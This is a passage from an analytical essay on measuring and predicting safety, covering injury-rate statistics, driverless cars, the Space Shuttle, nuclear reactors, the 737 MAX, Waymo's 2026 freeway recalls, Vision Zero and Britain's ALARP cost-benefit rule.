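The remedy is less convincing, because Hollnagel and colleagues also propose a count. They write that the more things go right, the higher the level of safety. But when the total is known, counting successes gives the same information as counting failures. If a procedure fails once in 10,000 times, it succeeds 9,999 times. Halving the failures raises the success rate from 99.99 to 99.995 per cent, which is no easier to detect than the fall in failures. A hospital could also raise its raw count of successes by treating more patients, even while harming more of them.

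Leveson adds that many things that go right, such as patients enjoying their meals, have nothing to do with safety, and that others, such as higher profits from cutting staff, may reduce it. She also denies that anyone practises Safety-I as Hollnagel describes it, since engineers have tried to prevent accidents in advance for at least a century.

To measure the ability to cope with varying conditions, researchers would have to vary the conditions or watch them vary. They could record, for instance, how many extra patients a ward can admit before nurses start skipping checks. Hollnagel and colleagues recommend studying everyday work closely in addition to studying accidents.

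### When one rate decides who gets the bonus

American companies have relied for about fifty years on a single indicator of workplace safety, the total recordable incident rate:

rate = recordable injuries and illnesses × 200,000 / hours worked.

A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year, so the rate is roughly the percentage of workers hurt in a year. An injury is recordable if, for example, it needs more than first aid or keeps someone off work. A cut that needs four stitches therefore counts as much as a death, and a falling beam that just misses someone does not count.

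Companies use the total recordable incident rate (TRIR) to choose contractors and assess managers, although Oguz Erkal and Hallowell (2023), in *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments*, note that it was never explicitly intended for comparisons. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, tested whether the rate is suitable for these uses. They fitted statistical models to at least 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies, then checked how well each company's past rate predicted its later rate. The models succeeded in only 2 to 4 per cent of trials, and the researchers concluded that 96 to 98 per cent of the change in the rate is random.

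That conclusion goes a little too far, because a change may have a cause that the model leaves out. But chance must play a very large part. If a company has ten equally safe building sites, each working 200,000 hours a year with one expected recordable injury, the Poisson distribution gives each site a 37 per cent chance of no injuries, a 37 per cent chance of exactly one and a 26 per cent chance of two or more. If the company pays a bonus for an injury-free year, about four of the ten managers will get it, and two or three others may have to explain why they had at least twice the expected number of injuries. Each manager who got the bonus has only a 37 per cent chance of getting it again the following year.

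Larger firms have the same problem. In one of Hallowell and colleagues' invented cases, a firm has 7 injuries in 980,000 hours, a rate of 1.4, and a bigger firm has 24 in six million hours, a rate of 0.8. The difference could be due to chance. If both firms had the same underlying rate, the smaller one would suffer at least 7 of the 31 injuries about 13 per cent of the time. A client might well hire the bigger firm because of these figures anyway. To establish a rate of 1.0 to within 0.05, a company would need about 300 million hours, or a year's work by 150,000 people.

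Rewarding a low injury rate also gives people a reason to alter the records instead of making the work safer. A manager can lower the rate by persuading an injured worker to make do with first aid, which may harm the worker. *Safety Metrics*, from the trade magazine SHP, warns that under-reporting and misclassification make such rates unreliable.

Hallowell and colleagues found no association between the injury rate and deaths, which suggests that a company could reduce minor injuries for years without making a fatal accident less likely. But ten companies have few deaths to study, so the study could easily have missed a weak link. SHP cites American research on a very large set of mining data, where such indicators did help predict deaths. The injury rate may therefore be informative about a whole industry but nearly useless for judging one manager's performance over a year.

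### Safe enough for whom?

The social scientist Jack Stilgoe found two rival ways of talking about safety among the people who build driverless cars. For a study published in 2021, he and his team interviewed 50 developers, researchers and policymakers in Britain, elsewhere in Europe and the United States. Supporters of one narrative, which he calls "safety-in-numbers", assume that automation will make roads safer and look for figures to show progress. In 2020, for example, a Tesla director announced that the company's cars had driven three billion miles on Autopilot, its limited automated driving system. But several engineers Stilgoe interviewed dismissed raw mileage, and one said that a hundred million miles in the Nevada desert would not help him in London.

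The other narrative, "safety-by-design", was more common among engineers who had worked on other dangerous machines. They wanted to know why a car behaves as it does, and what happens when part of it fails. One said that nobody could take personal responsibility for a neural network whose decisions could not be explained. An AI specialist at a start-up disagreed, arguing that people accept vaccines they do not understand because the statistics show more benefit than harm.

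Stilgoe thinks both groups neglect what the technology is for. He also drew on a public dialogue that the British transport ministry helped commission, in which 150 people discussed driverless cars in 2018 and 2019. One woman asked how she could be sure of her safety in a shared driverless car late at night. Another participant accepted that engineers would learn from accidents, but did not want their own family to be the ones hurt. Others worried about jobs and public transport. Stilgoe concludes that "How safe is safe enough?" leads to two more questions, "safe enough for what?" and "safe enough for whom?"

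A dialogue with 150 people can reveal concerns that engineers have missed, but it cannot show how common they are. Some of these concerns, such as losing a job, are not about safety in any ordinary sense, and a measure of safety that had to include them would soon cover everything people care about. The woman's question does concern safety, because an assault in a driverless taxi is certainly harm. Researchers could count such assaults, but the crash-rate comparisons leave them out.

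Even when everyone agrees to count only deaths, it matters who is at risk. For example, driverless cars that replace a city's human drivers might protect their passengers very well but be worse than those drivers at noticing pedestrians.

| Residents | Number | Deaths a year before | Deaths a year after | Rate per 100,000 before | Rate per 100,000 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly travel by car | 800,000 | 70 | 30 | 8.8 | 3.8 |
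| Mostly walk | 200,000 | 30 | 40 | 15 | 20 |
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 100 | 70 | 10 | 7 |

Total deaths fall by 30 per cent, while deaths among people who walk rise by a third. Before the change, walkers were 1.7 times as likely to die as people who travelled by car, and afterwards they are 5.3 times as likely. If most walkers are too poor to own a car, they bear the extra risk and get little of the benefit. A company could truthfully advertise that its cars had made the city safer, even though they had made it more dangerous for pedestrians.

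### Measuring several things and weighing them

The table for the imaginary city measures the distribution of deaths perfectly well. What it cannot show is how much the distribution matters.

A quantity with several dimensions can still be measured. Doctors, for example, report blood pressure as two numbers. Construction researchers have taken a similar approach to the failings of the injury rate. Oguz Erkal and Hallowell propose assessing how well sites control high-energy hazards, and CSRA's *Alternatives to TRIR*, a list from Hallowell's research group, includes an indicator based on the severity of injuries. Exponent (2023), an engineering consultancy, describes researchers' argument that several indicators together capture more than any one alone.

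When one system is better than another on every measure, we can rank them without weighing the measures against each other. Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes, airbag crashes and serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, so their record is better however many minor injuries we think equal a serious one. In the imaginary city, the measures conflict, because forty fewer people die in cars but ten more die on foot. A council that votes on the basis of these deaths implicitly weighs them against each other, even if its members refuse to do so explicitly. If it approves the cars, it treats a pedestrian's death as at most four times as bad as a passenger's, and if it rejects them, as at least four times as bad.

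Governments and companies constantly weigh different harms against each other, often without noticing. By one estimate, British train operators have been willing to spend tens of millions of pounds per life saved, while affordable improvements to car safety go unfunded. The weights these choices imply may be indefensible, but stating them openly would at least let people object.

The council could reject the cars without weighing deaths at all, by holding that nobody may put one group in greater danger for the benefit of another. Applied strictly, this rule would forbid most new roads and many new medicines, so few people could follow it consistently. A milder version might forbid only large increases in danger to people who were already worse off. Either way, the council would need separate death counts for each group to know whether a proposal broke the rule. It would also have good reason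 to ask the manufacturer why the cars hit more pedestrians, since a better sensor might save the ten pedestrians without causing any passenger deaths.

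## Do track records and calculated risks predict later failures?

A regulator who licenses a reactor or a robotaxi needs to know how it will behave in the future. People who judge safety by counting past harm expect the past rate to continue. Those who argue from design expect a careful risk calculation to hold even before the system has a track record, and those who doubt testing expect both methods to go wrong when the safety target is very strict or the system is new. We can partly test these expectations, because people have estimated the safety of several machines and then used them for years.

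### The Space Shuttle

On 28 January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, and its crew of seven died. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated, wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986). He found that people at NASA put the chance of losing the vehicle and crew on a flight at anywhere from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers the very low ones. Feynman noted that at a risk of 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

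The range safety officer made the most straightforward estimate by studying the record of earlier rockets. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no people. They argued that because the Shuttle did, its chance of success was necessarily very close to 1. They were inferring the Shuttle's safety from the need for it to be safe, so their figure was hardly an estimate.

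NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times before retiring it in 2011, and lost Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. At a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, the expected number of losses is 1.35, and the chance of two or more is 39 per cent. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, the chance of two or more is about one in a million. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was therefore roughly right, although two losses are compatible with any risk from about 1 in 19 to 1 in 560.

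The Shuttle's own record would have been far less useful to anyone deciding whether to launch Challenger. The Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss, which by the rule of 3 shows only that the risk of a loss per flight was probably below 1 in 8. Even if the true risk had been 1 in 100, there would have been a 79 per cent chance of 24 flights without a loss, so the record was almost no evidence for the managers' figure.

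NASA drew comfort from shuttle flights that had landed safely despite known problems. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on several flights before a seal failed on Challenger. On one of those earlier flights, the gas had eroded a seal to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not expected any erosion, so the erosion was a sign that something was wrong and that nobody knew how deep the next burn would go. Foam insulation had also come loose on earlier flights that landed safely, before a piece hit Columbia's wing and the shuttle was lost.

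The Shuttle case supports counting harm, but the useful count covered other rockets over a much longer history. The case also shows that a single average can describe a changing machine poorly. NASA's analysts later concluded that the Shuttle's risk had fallen almost tenfold over the programme, mostly in steps after the two accidents, when engineers finally corrected the main causes. So the overall rate of 1 in 67 was probably too low for the first flight and too high for the last.

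### Nuclear reactors

In 1975 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published WASH-1400, a probabilistic risk assessment that calculated reactor risks from failure data for generic parts. It estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. *Disowning Fukushima* (Downer, 2013) describes many experts' objections to the method. Brookhaven National Laboratory, the NRC's first choice to do the work, thought it would be "charlatanism" to predict probabilities from so little data. In 1978 an NRC-sponsored review group found that such studies did not sufficiently stress their uncertainties. The NRC then conceded that it did not consider the overall figure reliable.

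A year later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. WASH-1400 had drawn attention to this kind of accident by finding that small coolant leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks on which regulators had concentrated. The study was therefore a good guide to what could go wrong, whether or not its estimate of the total risk was accurate.

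Civil power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide and have had three major core-damage accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986, and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, where three cores melted. The table compares this record with several calculated or target frequencies, treating accidents as independent.

| Core-damage frequency per reactor-year | Where the figure comes from | Expected accidents in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
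|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | International target for older plants | 2 | 32% |
| 1 in 20,000 | WASH-1400 | 1 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | International target for new plants | 0.2 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1.6 million | Manufacturer's figure for the EPR | 0.0125 | 1 in 3 million |

Downer and Ramana (2020), in *Empires built on sand*, argue that catastrophic accidents have been orders of magnitude more frequent than official assessments predicted, and that regulators should stop treating those assessments as established facts. The table only partly supports their argument. The record is compatible with the first figure and barely compatible with the second. It is very unlikely that the fleet as a whole has been as safe as the last figure implies, but nobody claimed that it was. That figure is for the EPR, a recent design that has contributed almost nothing to the 20,000 reactor-years.

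The critics have a better case on the accidents that people fear most. Chernobyl and Fukushima both released large amounts of radioactivity, a rate of about one such accident in 10,000 reactor-years. The usual international target for older plants is one in 100,000. At that rate, the chance of two or more such accidents over the same period would be less than 2 per cent.

The result also depends on what counts as an accident. Counting each Fukushima core separately gives five events, or one in 4,000 reactor-years. Adding four smaller accidents in which fuel melted, at Fermi 1 in Michigan, Lucens in Switzerland and twice at Saint-Laurent in France, gives nine, or about one in 2,200. Fukushima should count as three events when estimating how many cores are likely to melt, but as closer to one when judging the role of chance, because a single tsunami disabled all three reactors. The shared cause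 is also a problem for calculations that treat neighbouring reactors separately. Downer notes that fallout from the first explosion at Fukushima hampered work on the other reactors.

Defenders of the industry reply that these accidents are weak evidence about the reactors people would build today. Chernobyl was a Soviet design without the strong containment building that Western regulators require. At Fukushima, the operator had underestimated the height of a possible tsunami, an error other operators can correct in their own estimates. Newer reactors have more backup systems, and some can cool themselves for days without outside power.

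Each of these points has some merit. Excluding Chernobyl is reasonable if the analyst also excludes the years that similar Soviet reactors have run. That leaves two accidents in somewhat fewer reactor-years. Excluding Fukushima is harder to justify. Overlooking a large wave is the sort of mistake that could make a calculated risk too low, and anyone relying on the next calculation needs to know how often analysts make such mistakes. Downer complains that experts can "disown" every failure this way, so that no accident ever counts against their method.

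The industry could instead treat the improved fleet as new and count only its clean record since Fukushima, as Littlewood recommends for repaired software. That record is about 6,000 reactor-years long, so by the rule of 3 it shows a risk below about 1 in 2,000 per reactor-year. Confirming the EPR's figure would take 4.8 million reactor-years without core damage, or nearly 11,000 years if all of the world's roughly 440 reactors were EPRs.

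Newer designs may well be much safer, and I would expect many of their extra safeguards to help.

 

But the evidence for this comes from their design. The operating record cannot confirm the very low figures or, so far, refute them.

Overconfidence in such figures can also make an accident worse by discouraging preparation, even though a plant loses little by preparing for an accident that never happens. Downer and Ramana write that the United States plans evacuations for minor radiation leaks but not for more serious ones, because regulators class those as "hypothetical". At Fukushima, Downer reports, workers borrowed torches from nearby homes to read the gauges, and the emergency plans did not mention cooling the cores with seawater.

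On the whole, the reactor record supports doubts about claims of ultra-high reliability. It gives more support to arguments for safety based on a system's design where the claims are modest, and where engineers use the calculation to find weak points.

### Jetliners and the aviation paradox

Airliners are the best counterexample to these doubts. In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2017) accepts that they appear to be as reliable as the calculations predict. Unlike reactors, airliners are built in thousands of nearly identical copies, so they soon accumulate enough flights to check the predictions. Yet the calculations ought to be inaccurate, since they assume that laboratory tests resemble real flight and that parts fail independently.

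Downer argues that airliners are reliable mainly because of what engineers have learned from aircraft in service, including from disasters such as the Comet's, rather than because of the calculations. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, so most of a new airliner's design has already flown for millions of hours on older models. When an aircraft crashes, investigators look for the cause and engineers correct it throughout the fleet. Downer contrasts this with Concorde, a radical design with a tiny fleet. It had no fatal accident until July 2000, when one crash in fewer than 100,000 flights gave it a far worse fatal accident rate than ordinary jetliners.

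The explanation is persuasive, but it separates experience from calculation too sharply. If a new airliner uses a pump that has already run for 50 million hours, the pump's failure rate has been measured, and a calculation that includes it is partly a summary of experience. Some large design changes have also gone well. The 777 was Boeing's first airliner with electronic rather than mechanical flight controls, and it flew for 18 years before a passenger died in a crash. Downer could fairly answer that Airbus and military aircraft had already used similar controls for years.

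The Boeing 737 MAX is a harsher test. The 737 had been in service since 1968, and the generation before the MAX had roughly one fatal crash in ten million flights. The MAX entered service in 2017 with larger engines mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled in some steep climbs. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

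On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way on 10 March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people. By then the MAX had made roughly half a million flights. At the previous generation's fatal crash rate, the chance of two fatal crashes in that many flights would have been about one in 800.

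Boeing misjudged the severity of an MCAS malfunction more than its frequency. Its analysts assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation in normal flight and respond within seconds, so they classed it as "major", a category of failure that the usual rules allow up to once in 100,000 flight hours. MCAS malfunctioned on three flights in perhaps a million hours, well within that limit. If the analysts had classed the failure as catastrophic, the limit would have been once in a billion hours, and Boeing could not have relied on a single sensor.

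After the first crash, the FAA estimated that, without a correction, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It still let the aircraft keep flying, with new instructions to pilots, while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first. Regulators then grounded the MAX, for 20 months in the United States. The revised MCAS compares two sensors, and pilots now train for its failure in a simulator.

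The MAX supports Downer's view that a track record applies only to the parts of a design that stay the same, since fifty years of 737 flights provided no evidence about MCAS. It also supports the argument from design, because a reviewer could see without a crash that one faulty sensor could repeatedly push the nose down. The people who approved the aircraft relied too much on its resemblance to earlier ones and did not examine the change closely enough.

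### Waymo on the freeway

Driverless cars change much faster than airliners. Waymo had tested on freeways for years and had a very good crash record on city streets when it began offering passengers freeway trips in November 2025. Its cars then began driving into lanes that road crews had closed.

| Date in 2026 | Entries | Place | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how cars respond to closures |
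| 18 May | 7 | San Francisco Bay Area | Suspended freeway driving, then recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Not specified | Updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | Highway 101, near Burlingame | Halted freeway service nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles |

The first two rows come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's own account. In Phoenix the cars drove past ramp closure signs. In the Bay Area they drove between the cones, because the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave more weight to avoiding other hazards. On 16 June Waymo began installing new software meant to help the cars recognise construction zones and slow down when they might be in one. It started to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

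The later figures come from Waymo's November recall (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*; Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). The three cars near Burlingame entered lanes marked with cones three days after another update. In a separate incident that week, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them.

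California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department cited repeated entries into zones where people were working, which had continued after earlier corrections. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo also stopped freeway rides elsewhere, although it still tests there with specialists behind the wheel. On 30 November, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a remedy and had simply removed the cars' ability to use freeways.

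None of the entries caused a reported collision or injury, and Waymo's overall crash record remained much better than that of human drivers. *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026) reports both the entries and the crash record, which can seem to contradict each other.

They are compatible because an overall rate is an average, weighted by where the cars drive. If s is the share of miles on freeways,

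overall rate = (1 − s) × street rate + s × freeway rate.

Suppose, using invented figures, that Waymo's crash rate is 80 per cent below the human rate on streets but twice the human rate on freeways, and that freeways make up 2 per cent of its miles. Its overall rate is then 0.98 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 2 = 0.236 of the human rate. The fleet would look about 76 per cent safer than human drivers, even though it was twice as dangerous on freeways. Waymo's actual freeway crash rate may be excellent, but we can't tell from the overall rate.

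The same formula applies to software, using each version's share of the miles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so it is hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that earlier versions drove. Waymo's published comparison also ends in June, before the autumn entries.

The lack of injuries also doesn't show that the entries were harmless. Waymo has reported 24 of them, and the Shuttle had flown safely 24 times before Challenger, so the rule of 3 gives the same limit in both cases. As many as one entry in eight might lead to a collision. Even this limit is too low, because the rule treats the entries as independent, when in fact cars with the same software made the same mistake at the same cones. There were thirteen entries in the six months before the first recall, or about one every two weeks. If they had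 occurred independently, the chance of seven on a given day would be less than one in 100 billion.

In Waymo's defence, people also drive into construction zones, and nobody has a comparable count of how often they do so without crashing. It is also unclear whether the June update helped. Waymo recorded 13 entries before it and 11 after, but its cars may have driven many more freeway miles in the second period, and outsiders can't judge without the mileage for each. The autumn entries do show that the update did not solve the problem, although Waymo had thought it good enough to put its cars back on the freeway.

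Waymo's cars also sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo changed the software and then recalled the cars in December 2025. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the known violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy in November 2026.

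Waymo's experience therefore supports measuring safety by counting harm on the streets where its cars have driven most, and nothing since has cast doubt on that record. The count was little help for a new kind of road. California's regulators were right to act on the hazard instead of waiting for an injury, since a car at freeway speed among construction workers could easily kill several of them.

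### Scoring forecasts

Much of the disagreement over these cases persists because people interpret the figures after an accident, when they can argue that it involved an old design or that the estimate was never meant to cover a tsunami. Companies and regulators could avoid this by registering forecasts before a system goes into use. Each forecast would define a failure, specify the setting and the version of the design or software, and give the number of failures expected for a given exposure.

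Someone independent could then score the forecasts. A common method gives a forecaster a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability they gave to what happened. For the Shuttle, a forecast of a 1 in 100 chance of loss per flight would have received a penalty of 0.01 for each safe flight and 4.6 for each loss, or about 10.5 over the whole programme. A forecast of 1 in 100,000 would have received almost no penalty for the safe flights but 11.5 for each loss, or 23 in total. Before Challenger, however, the second forecast would have had a slightly lower penalty than the first, so a bad forecast can score well for years when failures are rare.

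Forecasters should therefore also predict events that happen more often. A reactor's analysts could forecast how many times its generators will fail to start, or how often one fault will disable two systems at once. Bad forecasts of these events would be a reason to distrust the core-damage figure, though good ones would not prove it right. An accident would be much more informative about that figure than the absence of one. The manufacturer's figure implies only a one in 400 chance of any core damage if 100 EPRs run for 40 years, so a single accident would all but refute it.

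Driverless fleets drive enough miles for their injury crash rates to be assessed quite quickly. At four million miles a week, Waymo would drive 24 million miles with a software version that lasted six weeks. At its past rate, it would have about 16 injury crashes in that distance, compared with about 90 for human drivers by Waymo's benchmark. That distance is plenty to detect a version that drives as badly as people do, but far too short to draw conclusions about deaths, since human drivers would average only about half a fatal crash over it.

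California could try this before it lets Waymo back onto the freeway. Waymo would forecast how often its cars will enter closed lanes, then report its freeway miles and every entry. Because several cars can make the same mistake on the same night, the forecast should count separate episodes as well as cars. Suppose Waymo predicted at most one episode per million freeway miles and then had five in the first million. If the prediction were right, the chance of a result that bad would be less than 1 in 250, and the department could withdraw its permission before anyone was hurt.

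## Can safety always be increased?

Airlines aim for no accidents at all, and Sweden aims for no deaths on its roads. Such goals rest on the belief that people can always make a system safer than it is. This belief combines four claims:

- Some risk always remains.
- Some available measure would lower it.
- That measure would not raise other risks by as much.
- It would be worth its cost.

The claim that some risk remains is hard to dispute. Britain's Health and Safety Executive tells its staff in *ALARP "at a glance"* that nobody can remove all the risk from an activity without stopping it. The other claims do not follow from this one, though people often treat them as if they did.

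At a railway crossing that already has lights and barriers, a driver might steer around the barrier and die once in 20,000 years. A bridge would remove this risk. But if the bridge lasts a century, it would save only 0.005 lives on average, and if there is a 1 in 100 chance that a worker dies building it, it would cause twice as many deaths as it prevents. At a busier crossing with one death in 500 years, the bridge would save 0.2 lives, and the only remaining question would be whether that justifies the price. At a third crossing, the ground might be too soft for any bridge, leaving no available way to lower the risk.

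Even if engineers could always find another improvement, the risk might never get close to zero. Suppose a machine has a risk of 1.5 in a million, and each year its engineers remove half of the risk above one in a million. The risk falls every year but always stays above one in a million, so the total reduction is always less than a third of the original risk.

### Airliners and Swedish roads

Airliners are the best evidence that large safety improvements can continue for a long time. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated a passenger's chance of dying on each flight, according to MIT News' *Study*.

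| Period | Boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk has fallen by a factor of 39, or by about half each decade. These figures show no sign of a level below which it cannot fall, though Barnett remarks that one might expect such a level. Many countries could also reduce the risk much further with methods that already exist. In the two safest groups of countries, passengers faced about one death per 80 million boardings in 2018–2022, while in the remaining countries the risk was 36.5 times as high as in the safest group.

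This record shows that effective measures were available for half a century, and that any new dangers they created in the air were smaller than the ones they removed. It does not show that every measure was worth its cost. It also does not show which measures worked, since Barnett told MIT News in an earlier interview that he was not offering a causal account.

In 1997, Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero, a road policy under which no number of deaths or serious injuries is acceptable in the long run. Its premise is that people will keep making mistakes, so the designers of roads and vehicles must ensure that a mistake does not expose anyone to more force than a human body can survive. Measures include barriers between opposing lanes on fast roads and a limit of 30 kilometres an hour where cars mix with pedestrians.

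Swedish road deaths fell from 541 in 1997 to about 210 in 2024. This is good evidence that many measures to reduce deaths were still available in 1997. It is weaker evidence that Sweden's goal of zero deaths led to those measures, because the country badly missed its first target of halving deaths by 2007, and deaths in Great Britain also fell by more than half between 1997 and 2024 without a national policy of aiming for zero.

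A speed limit of 30 kilometres an hour on every road would save lives, but Sweden has not imposed one, so its government evidently weighs deaths against travel time. It does this even though its Vision Zero policy officially rejects trading lives for money or time. The goal of zero deaths may still help by making officials justify each death they could have prevented.

### Protections that create new risks

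In *The Paradoxes of Almost Totally Safe Transportation Systems* (2001), René Amalberti, a French doctor who studied human error in aviation, argued that methods which work well in moderately safe systems can fail in almost totally safe ones. He put the threshold at about one disaster in ten million events. At that level, engineers have dealt with the obvious causes, and the remaining accidents come from combinations of small events that each look harmless. Managers respond to each accident by adding rules and protections, and they rarely remove old ones. The rules start to conflict, and staff have to break some of them to get the work done. Operators also seldom see an error, so they get little practice at recovering from one. The added rules and protections may then cause some of the remaining accidents.

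Britain's nuclear industry has some of these symptoms. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) found that safety cases had become so long that people might no longer see what mattered in them. It also describes a reactor design that kept its spent fuel pool on an upper deck, as such reactors normally do. Some inspectors objected, citing a limit on lifting heights from Sizewell B, a different type of reactor. They suggested alternatives, including a ramp that needed a 230-metre structure, but some of the alternatives would have increased the risk. The regulator eventually accepted the original design. The government had appointed the taskforce to modernise regulation, so the taskforce was looking for excessive caution, and the review does not say how much the risk would have risen. Even so, the case shows that a measure proposed for safety can reduce it.

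Amalberti seems to have been too pessimistic about the limit. He and Barnett used different units, but one death per 80 million boardings is much safer than the level at which he expected trouble. Airlines and regulators kept finding ways to improve safety. His argument is better read as a warning that another rule may not help than as a prediction that progress must stop.

People can also cancel out a protection by taking more risks. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had done this in response to the safety equipment that federal law had required in cars since the 1960s. He calculated that fewer people died inside cars, but that deaths among people outside them rose enough to offset the whole benefit.

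Later studies differ on the size of the effect. When a Munich taxi company fitted some of its cars with anti-lock brakes, those cars had about as many accidents over three years as the ones without, so the offset was roughly complete. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) studied American states as they introduced seat-belt laws. They found that belts saved lives, though fewer than NHTSA had estimated, and found no significant increase in deaths among people outside the cars. The difference makes sense, because a driver notices better brakes at every hard stop and can use them to go faster, while a belt has no noticeable effect until a crash.

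A complete offset is also implausible for strong protections. NHTSA estimates that a belt cuts the risk of death for someone in the front seat of a car by about 45 per cent. To cancel this benefit, belted drivers would have to crash 1.82 times as often (1 / 0.55). If they crashed 5 per cent more often, their risk would still fall by 42 per cent. But the belt does not protect pedestrians, so their risk would rise by the full 5 per cent.

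The long-term record suggests that offsetting has been limited overall. According to The Conversation, British road deaths fell from about 100 per billion vehicle kilometres in 1950 to around five. Better medicine contributed, but drivers clearly did not offset all the benefit of better cars and roads.

### Learning from mistakes

Another objection comes from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argues in *Searching for Safety* that taking risks makes life safer, because people learn from small failures how to recover from larger ones. He calls this resilience and contrasts it with anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers. A society that bans a technology until someone proves it harmless can't learn from the failures it would have had, and it keeps whatever dangers the technology would have removed. Wildavsky called this policy "trial without error". Days after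 the accident at Three Mile Island, he wrote a letter with that title, defending his view that avoiding all risk is the greatest risk (Wildavsky, 1979).

The history of airliners supports Wildavsky to some extent, since engineers learned about metal fatigue from the Comet crashes. But he makes an exception for some large-scale harms, which he thinks society should try to prevent, and reactor accidents surely belong among them.

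Wildavsky also argues that safety measures use up money that protects people in other ways. His *Richer is Safer* (1981) points out that in British data, people with lower incomes had higher death rates at every age. A regulation that makes a whole country slightly poorer might therefore cause deaths that nobody connects with it. In 1999 the economists Randall Lutter, John Morrall and Kip Viscusi estimated one such death for every 15 million dollars a regulation costs. At that rate, Hansson's lifeboats, at a billion dollars per life saved, would cause about 67 deaths for each life they saved.

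This figure may overstate the deaths caused by spending on safety. Poor health also makes people poor, which exaggerates the effect of income on death rates, and the money spent on lifeboats pays people's wages. But the true number of deaths is probably above zero, and even a small effect could make a very expensive measure do more harm than good.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British law deals with cost by requiring employers to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The usual interpretation comes from a 1949 case, Edwards v National Coal Board, in which the Court of Appeal described an owner weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may refuse a measure only if that sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. Employers must therefore take some measures that an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject because their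 costs exceed their benefits.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives an example using values from 2003. A chemical plant will run for 25 years and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding each year. The expected benefit of removing that risk is the number of people an explosion would harm, times the value of preventing each harm, times 0.00001 per year, times 25 years.

| Harm in an explosion | People | Value of preventing each | Expected benefit over 25 years |
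|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

The company then multiplies the total by a disproportion factor. HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk. The factor has no fixed formula, but HSE's guidance includes the nuclear inspectors' rule of thumb, which is up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

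The £93,000 limit is small for preventing an explosion that could kill 20 people, and it depends heavily on the estimated frequency. If the chance were 1 in 10,000 a year, the limit would be about £930,000. Nobody could tell which estimate is right by watching the plant, because an explosion during its whole life is unlikely under both (0.025 per cent and 0.25 per cent). HSE therefore expects companies to show how the result of a cost-benefit analysis changes with its inputs, and does not let them rely on the analysis alone or use it to avoid established good practice.

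The rule also covers new risks that a measure creates. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's guidance for inspectors, states that if a measure transfers risk to other people, the company should subtract the added risk from the benefits. But the company counts only its own costs, so the test largely leaves out the wider losses that concerned Wildavsky.

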